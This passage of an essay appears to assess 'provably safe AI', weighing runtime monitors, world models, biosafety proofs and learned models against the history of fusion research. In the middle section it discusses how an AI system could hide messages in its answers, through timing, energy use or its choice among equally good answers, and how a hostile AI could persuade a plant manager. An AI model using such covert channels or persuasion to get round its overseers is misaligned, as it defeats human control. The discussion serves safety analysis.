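A runtime monitor compares measurements with the model's predictions while the system runs. If they disagree, the system switches to a cautious fallback. Ammann relies on this as a further defence against errors in the model.

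How well it works depends on the margin. Suppose W is 2, the real disturbance is 5 and the fallback cools the room by 8 degrees in ten minutes.

- If the controller was aiming for 44, the room reaches 49. The model allowed at most 46, so the monitor starts the fallback. Even another disturbance of 5 then leaves the room at 46.
- If the controller was aiming for 47, the room reaches 52 before the monitor detects anything wrong.
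- If the thermometer has stuck at 45, the monitor sees no problem at any temperature.
- If the extra heat comes from a fire, the monitor detects it, but turning off the heater won't help.

A monitor therefore helps when an error shows up in the measurements before it causes harm and while the fallback still works. A laboratory that released a new pathogen might get no warning until people fell ill.

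In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. He is right about a guarantee that covers the real world, but Ammann's depends on the model, so monitoring is still useful. The safety of the whole system then depends on the sensors and the fallback as well as the proof. A commenter who works on the approach thought "guaranteed" was a misleading name for one layer of protection among several.

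### Viruses and people

Biology makes it much harder to find a bound that is both sound and useful. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesisers should run only with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which he said would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also said in his talk that about 40% of the RNA in humans has no known function. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating a whole human body for years.

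Ammann suggests a cautious test instead. A computer would check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. Because the test overapproximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

She accepts that this cannot be done today. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

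Omohundro says the critics misread the original proposal. He wants synthesisers to make only sequences that a biosafety authority has approved and digitally signed. The proof would then cover the signature check and the tamper-resistant hardware, which are far easier to model than a virus. This looks like the most practical idea in the exchange, though people would still have to judge which sequences were safe.

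Human behaviour is harder still to model. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developers can't know whether someone will post a reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Ammann considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, and for any problem that depends on what individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out across a large group.

Yet Ammann also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Another commenter based an answer on her proposal for stopping an AI system from hiding messages in its output. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the system can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, they could use the system up to N times.

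The same commenter objected that nobody knows a safe value of N, and that the time or energy the system takes to answer could carry extra information. The commenter added that most useful tasks have many acceptable answers. Ammann would then limit the information in the choice among them, but picking one of 1,024 equally good designs already conveys 10 bits.

Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about all of advanced AI when arguing that it is necessary. The criticism is fair for risks that involve persuading people. Ammann's best answer is that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, even if nobody could prove anything about its conversations.

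### AI help with modelling

Dickson expected AI to get better at proofs but not to transform modelling until it was superhuman, which would be too late. He argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, so adding AI systems of ordinary expert ability might not change much.

Ammann wants AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and look for surprising cases, while experts check the result. An assistant for the timber room might ask what happens on a hot afternoon when every machine is running, and so show that 2 degrees is too low. She would not let AI write the whole model, because an untrustworthy system could build in errors that suited it.

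The forecast about proofs has come true, but evidence on modelling is thinner. Dantas and colleagues' review found that AI systems often mistranslate requirements into formal language, though the newest systems may do better. Some of the work also requires physical measurement. An assistant can propose that disturbances never exceed 6 degrees, but someone has to measure the room to check.

### Five domains, from easiest to hardest

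| Domain | What the model must describe | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rules that people wrote, and the hardware beneath them | Proofs of an operating-system kernel and most of a compiler |
| Chips | Digital logic, then heat, noise and manufacturing faults | Proofs of parts such as arithmetic circuits |
| Power grids | Well-known physics with uncertain weather, demand and faults | Plans for grids; working backup controllers in aircraft |
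| Laboratories | Biology that is partly unknown | Simulation of one very simple cell |
| People | Behaviour, beliefs and responses to persuasion | Simple limits, such as how fast someone can walk |

AI now writes some proved software. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title as Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is also trying to verify the messaging app Signal. In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, Lummis (2026) warned that the methods behind AI's most impressive mathematical proofs don't carry over directly to software. Claude wrote its proved kernel for Lean later that year.

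Even for software, proving that a program does its job is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else. A commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. Such a proof would need a model of every system the program might reach.

Chip designers have a strong reason to use proofs because faults are expensive to fix after manufacture. Engineers reported in 2023 that they had proved a circuit for high-precision division correct in 7.5 hours of computing, after splitting the problem into parts. But designers still rely on simulation and random tests for complete chips, and a proof about digital logic doesn't rule out a manufacturing defect.

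Ammann considers power grids a good fit because engineers understand the physics. The Safeguarded AI programme turned to cybersecurity before demonstrating a controller for a grid. The closest working example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for aircraft, although its task is much narrower than balancing a grid.

For laboratories, Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes of a cell's life, using a cell with an unusually small set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Models of people are even cruder, and self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash. Engineers can still prove limited properties if they assume almost nothing about what people want, as with the delivery robot that allowed for people walking in any direction.

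### Models that learn from data

AI developers also use "world model" for a neural network that learns from video, sensor readings and records of actions to predict how its surroundings will change. Such models could save engineers from describing every situation by hand. But *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging them in safety-critical uses. The most mature models produce convincing images, but their physics may still be wrong. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, could keep a scene consistent for only a few minutes when it came out in 2025.

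*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that good prediction is not enough to support a guarantee. A model may learn that collisions are more common in fog without capturing what would happen to a particular car if its sensors got worse. The model's assumptions and the limits of its accuracy usually have to come from outside the model.

Engineers could try to bound a learned model's errors by testing it. If n independent tests produce no error larger than some limit, then with 95% confidence the chance of a larger one is at most about

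3 / n.

Suppose a network predicts the timber room's temperature and is never wrong by more than 4 degrees in 3,000 ten-minute periods, or about three weeks. The chance of a larger error is then at most 0.1% per period. A year has 52,560 periods, so this still allows about 53 larger errors a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would take three years of tests without a larger error. One sunny afternoon also produces dozens of similar readings, which aren't independent, so the engineers would need even more data.

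The calculation assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the tests, as Omohundro acknowledged in the comments on Dickson's essay. A hotter summer would break that assumption. The controller could also break it if it learned to choose settings where the network's predictions were favourable but wrong.

Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger in using the same learned model to train and test a system. If the model underestimates skidding in rain, a car can learn to drive too fast on wet roads and still pass the test. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that whoever deploys such a system should first show that the model is valid for its intended use.

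Mathematical methods can also bound a small network's output for every input in a given range. They might prove that the timber-room network never predicts more than 46 degrees, but they can't prove that the room will stay that cool. Hatfield-Dodds says even a model with a few billion parameters, which he considers very small, is far too large for verification tools to be useful. Ammann largely agrees. She would allow only much smaller networks inside a world model and keep the large AI system outside it.

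## How far does the comparison between fusion and provable safety hold?

Fusion researchers have worked on confinement for more than seventy years, while the walls, fuel supply and repair machinery of a power plant remain mostly untested. Someone who sees the same pattern in provable AI safety might argue like this:

1. Fusion researchers concentrated on confinement and left most of the downstream problems unsolved.
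2. Those problems could delay power plants for many years after confinement succeeds.
3. Provable safety has the same structure, with proofs as the headline problem and world models and specifications downstream.
4. The two fields are alike in whatever made fusion's downstream problems slow to solve.
5. Provable safety will therefore probably face a similar delay, even with cheap proofs.

No published work appears to make this argument, though several compare AI with fusion for other reasons. *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025) examines why fusion companies cooperate while AI companies race. *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* compares when the two technologies might arrive, and *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025) compares their early hopes of quick success. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* comes closest to the specification problem. It describes a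 hypothetical AI system that can design fusion generators, and argues that its designers must ask at least some of the right safety questions in advance. It uses fusion only as an example and doesn't discuss how fusion research developed.

The claims about fusion are fairly sound. Most of the downstream hardware is missing, although funding records don't show how far plasma research is responsible. The delay this could cause is still a forecast, because the lack of a blanket has not yet held up a reactor whose plasma was ready. The best evidence for a delay is how long the neutron source is taking.

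The claim about provable safety is only partly right. Tegmark and Omohundro treated proofs as the main difficulty in 2023, but Britain's Safeguarded AI programme named specification as a problem from its start in 2024. The argument depends most on the two fields being alike in relevant ways, and they differ in several.

### Early warnings

Both fields had early warnings. Fusion engineers described a breeding blanket in 1954, and computer scientists were arguing about specifications by 1979. That year, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, gave three reasons why program verification would be hard to justify and manage: many real programs are complicated to specify, programs keep changing, and they lack continuity. Changing one character can make a program do something completely different, whereas making a beam slightly thinner makes it only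 slightly weaker.

Warnings about the limits of physical world models also came quickly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* appeared within months of the main framework paper and argued that engineers had understood these limits for decades.

Fusion's history suggests that identifying a problem does little unless someone funds work on it. Provable safety has done somewhat better at funding such work. One part of the Safeguarded AI programme funds tools that help people write and audit models and specifications. Another, according to Ammann, studies how groups with different interests could agree on an acceptable level of risk.

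### Testing downstream work in advance

Engineers can't test a blanket under full operating conditions until they have a plasma that produces enough neutrons. But they could test a world model before anyone tried to prove anything about a controller, for example by comparing a model of a power grid with years of operating records.

The one important exception is that a capable AI system may act on its surroundings in ways no person has tried, so old records may not cover what it does. Running the system would then be the only complete test of the model, much as running a fusion plant is the only complete test of a first wall.

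AI could also speed up modelling much more than it could speed up materials testing, because computing cannot shorten irradiation. Suppose AI makes desk work a hundred times faster. A steel test with six months of planning and analysis and 30 months of irradiation, the IFMIF-DONES target for 20 dpa, would take just over 30 months instead of 36. A world model that needed 18 months of writing and six months of measurement would take just over six months instead of 24. The desk-work figures are invented.

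Fusion researchers already use AI, and ITER's *AI ignites innovation in fusion* lists the search for neutron-resistant materials as one use. But some of the most prominent work is on plasma confinement. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems and described the task as keeping the plasma stable within the machine's limits. AI can help choose which steels to irradiate, but it still needs data. Google DeepMind (2026) interviewed 25 experts to list the data that AI work on fusion needs.

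Some of the work on world models also can't be sped up. If the timber room's disturbances are worst in a hot summer, the engineers have to wait for one.

### Dependence on the headline solution

Fusion engineers had a good reason to postpone detailed blanket designs, since a blanket for Spitzer's figure-eight stellarator would not have fitted a tokamak. That reason is much weaker in provable safety, because neither the physics of a power grid nor the acceptable number of blackouts depends on whether a person or an AI system finds the proof.

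The form of the model depends on the proof tools. Engineers describe different systems with differential equations, random processes or diagrams of events, and a verifier may accept only some of these. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can express and combine all of these descriptions, because choosing one kind too early would limit what the tools could cover. She compares this language to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most database software. If the language works, engineers would not have to rewrite their models whenever proof methods changed.

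What a world model must include depends more on how capable the AI system is. A model for a simple thermostat can leave out the fan that draws in exhaust air, but if the controller might discover the fan, the model must include it. The required model therefore grows as AI improves, and a model that was adequate for one system may not be for its successor.

### Failures that nobody notices

Operators of a fusion plant soon notice a cracked coolant channel, because coolant enters the vacuum and the plasma stops. Less obvious damage, such as helium collecting at grain boundaries, eventually causes a crack or a leak. The plant may lose months of operation, and its engineers learn something about the wall.

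There may be no sign that a world model is wrong. The delivery robot's proof is as valid on the day a child runs into the corridor as on a day when everyone walks slowly. Years without an accident may mean only that the dangerous case hasn't occurred.

The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a fusion bomb, made such an error. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would do almost nothing, but it made tritium, as it does in a breeding blanket. Checking the arithmetic could not have revealed the missing reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

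*How hard a problem is alignment?* compares AI safety with the steam engine. Between about 1700 and 1900, engineers and inspectors made steam engines reasonably safe with valves, materials testing and building codes, and they could learn from boilers that burst. Fusion plants will probably also improve by learning from failures. Provable safety is in a worse position than fusion because this method works badly for AI systems whose first serious failure may be hidden or irreversible.

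### The value of partial success

A fusion power plant can generate electricity only if all its main parts, including the plasma and the blanket, work at once. Engineering work beyond plasma confinement has a few other uses, such as better steels for fission reactors.

Verification can be useful one component at a time. Dalrymple explained in his ARIA interview that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. A verified firewall could protect those connections without a model of society or even of the grid. Proof methods can also improve a design before anyone uses it. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, they helped find a way for an attacker to impersonate a client in a draft of TLS 1.3, a protocol for secure internet connections.

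But many partial successes may not add up to safe AI. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes verified systems as rare and mostly isolated from one another, and presents connecting them as the next task. Even a well-connected set of verified programs would leave out much of what an AI system might do. For example, a firewall can stop an AI system from breaking into a water plant's computers, but not from persuading the plant's manager to let it in. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but says it can't substitute for work on AI safety.

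These differences weaken the prediction of a general delay. Provable safety should deliver useful results in software sooner than fusion delivers electricity, because software needs fewer measurements and each verified part is useful on its own. The comparison with fusion is stronger for AI systems that act in the physical world, where engineers must measure the surroundings and may not notice a mistake in time.

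### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes borrowed the term *reverse salient* from military usage, where it means a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. In technology, it means the lagging part that holds back a whole system.

Hughes (1991) concludes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that deliberate improvements in some parts of a system often cause unintended malfunctions in others. He gives the ship's compass as an example. The magnetic compass worked well enough on wooden ships, but iron hulls and electric motors disturbed it. Better guns made the problem worse, because a small error in direction matters more at long range. Elmer Sperry and other inventors saw the opportunity and developed the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields don't affect.

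Fusion's magnets are a similar case, because better magnets improve confinement and make the machine cheaper but also cause the wall to wear out faster. Heninger says that superconducting tape developed at MIT made it possible to double the magnetic field planned for ITER, which cuts the volume a reactor needs by a factor of eight. If the reactor keeps its shape and power, each dimension halves, so the area of the wall falls to a quarter and the neutron load on each square metre rises fourfold. At 70% availability, a steel wall that would reach 20 dpa in 29 months under a load of 1 megawatt per square metre would then reach it in about seven months.

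Hughes's idea would have supported fusion's early focus on plasma. In 1958, when Princeton's B-3 held a plasma for microseconds, confinement was clearly the lagging part. By the 1980s tokamaks had improved greatly but neutron sources and fuel systems had hardly changed, so more effort should have shifted to them.

The bottleneck in provable safety has changed much faster than in fusion. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) still described formal verification as a fringe pursuit that AI would bring into ordinary software engineering. Within a year, AI was writing machine-checked proofs millions of lines long. Effort should now move to specifications, world models, and the growing volume of unverified software. Ammann argues that AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it.

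The lagging part need not be technical. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to make a new invention, so he often had to start a company as well as invent the device. Proofs face a similar obstacle, because a regulator has to be willing to accept a proof that somebody else produced. Ammann points out that the regulator would also need good reason to believe the proof is about the system actually in use.

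Reverse salients, the lagging components that hold back the rest of a system, are a poor guide to when to start work that takes decades. A fusion programme that waits until the lack of a neutron source is visibly delaying everything else will start building one too late.

### Tackling the hardest part first

Astro Teller runs X, a laboratory that began at Google and works on ambitious projects. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He advises the team to spend no time on the pedestal until the monkey can recite. People are tempted to build the pedestal first because it gives them something to show the boss.

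Foghorn, one of X's own projects, turned seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. The chemistry was relatively straightforward, and the hard part was making the fuel cheap enough. X would stop investing unless the team could show that this was possible within five years, and the team chose to end the project.

Confinement was a reasonable choice for fusion's hardest problem in the 1950s, so Teller's advice to tackle the hardest problem first would also have supported the order that researchers chose. But Foghorn's core technology worked, and the project still failed on cost. Lidsky feared something similar for fusion, a reactor that worked but that no one would want. On that view, a programme can have more than one problem that deserves an early test, and reliability was another for fusion.

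The advice also needs a correction for cost. Suppose a project must pass two tests. One costs £10 million and has a 50% chance of ending the project, while the other costs £1 million and has a 20% chance. Starting with the harder test costs 10 + 0.5 × 1 = £10.5 million on average, and starting with the cheaper one costs 1 + 0.8 × 10 = £9 million. When the tests are independent, the way to spend least is to begin with the one that has the highest

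chance of failure / cost.

This is a reason to do cheap studies of repair or tritium processing early, even for someone who thinks the plasma is more likely to fail. But this reasoning is based only on cost. If a test takes ten years, a team in a hurry has to start it at the same time as the others.

For provable safety, producing proofs looked like the hardest part in 2023, but modelling physical systems and people is now harder. A verified firewall could therefore be impressive without making progress on the hard part. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes the temptation among AI safety researchers to work on easier problems. In its example, Alice finds that she can't make progress on a hard problem and moves to other work, while Bob produces toy results, feels that he is getting somewhere and carries on, so incentives favour people like Bob.

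But X also tells its teams to make contact with the real world early, which is a good argument for the firewall because it can face real attackers within months. Ammann distinguishes between the scope of verification, meaning the kinds of system it can describe, and its scale, meaning how close verified products come to everyday use. Cybersecurity mainly tests scale. If the Safeguarded AI programme works only on cybersecurity before it ends, its results will provide little evidence about scope, where the hardest modelling problems are.

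### Ways to find downstream problems early

Whole-plant design studies force specialists to fit their parts together on paper. These studies have a good record of finding conflicts, such as the one in ARC between making the vessel strong and breeding enough tritium. They are much worse at producing estimates for work that nobody has done, such as the repair times in UWMAK-I.

A comparable study in AI safety would take one system, such as a grid controller, and list everything its guarantee needs, including each assumption, the measurements that support it and the person who must decide what counts as harm. This would cost little and might show early that an essential assumption cannot be tested.

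Readiness levels record what engineers have demonstrated. NASA introduced them in the 1970s, and the usual scale runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the complete system has worked in service. To pass the middle levels, a technology has to work in a relevant environment, which even a well-designed blanket can't fully do yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose levels for world models based on how much safety a model would provide if it worked. A model verified against the laws of physics ranks above one that experts have audited, though engineers are much further from building the verified model. Researchers would need a separate readiness scale to show how far each kind of model has progressed.

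Readiness levels can also mislead when engineers rate each part separately. In UKAEA's small repair trials, robots did each task reliably on its own but sometimes failed when they had to combine tasks. The storage systems with proved protocols had a similar weakness, since most of their bugs were in the code around the proved program.

Researchers look for these faults with small end-to-end demonstrations, which run the whole chain at once. MIT's BABY team bred, extracted and measured tritium in one experiment. This showed how much faster the tritium is released when hydrogen is present, which a breeding calculation would not have revealed. In the HACMS trials, hackers tested the connections between verified and unverified software by attacking a working helicopter instead of reviewing its proofs. Ammann's programme plans similar attacks on its verified systems but has not yet published results.

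A demonstration can expose only the problems that exist at its own size. BABY was too small to show whether a full blanket would breed enough tritium. Similarly, a controller proved safe for one heated room would not face most of the difficulties of a national grid. It would still need a measured world model, a specification that the users accept and a working fallback. A separate team could test it by opening the doors, moving the machines and trying to overheat the room.
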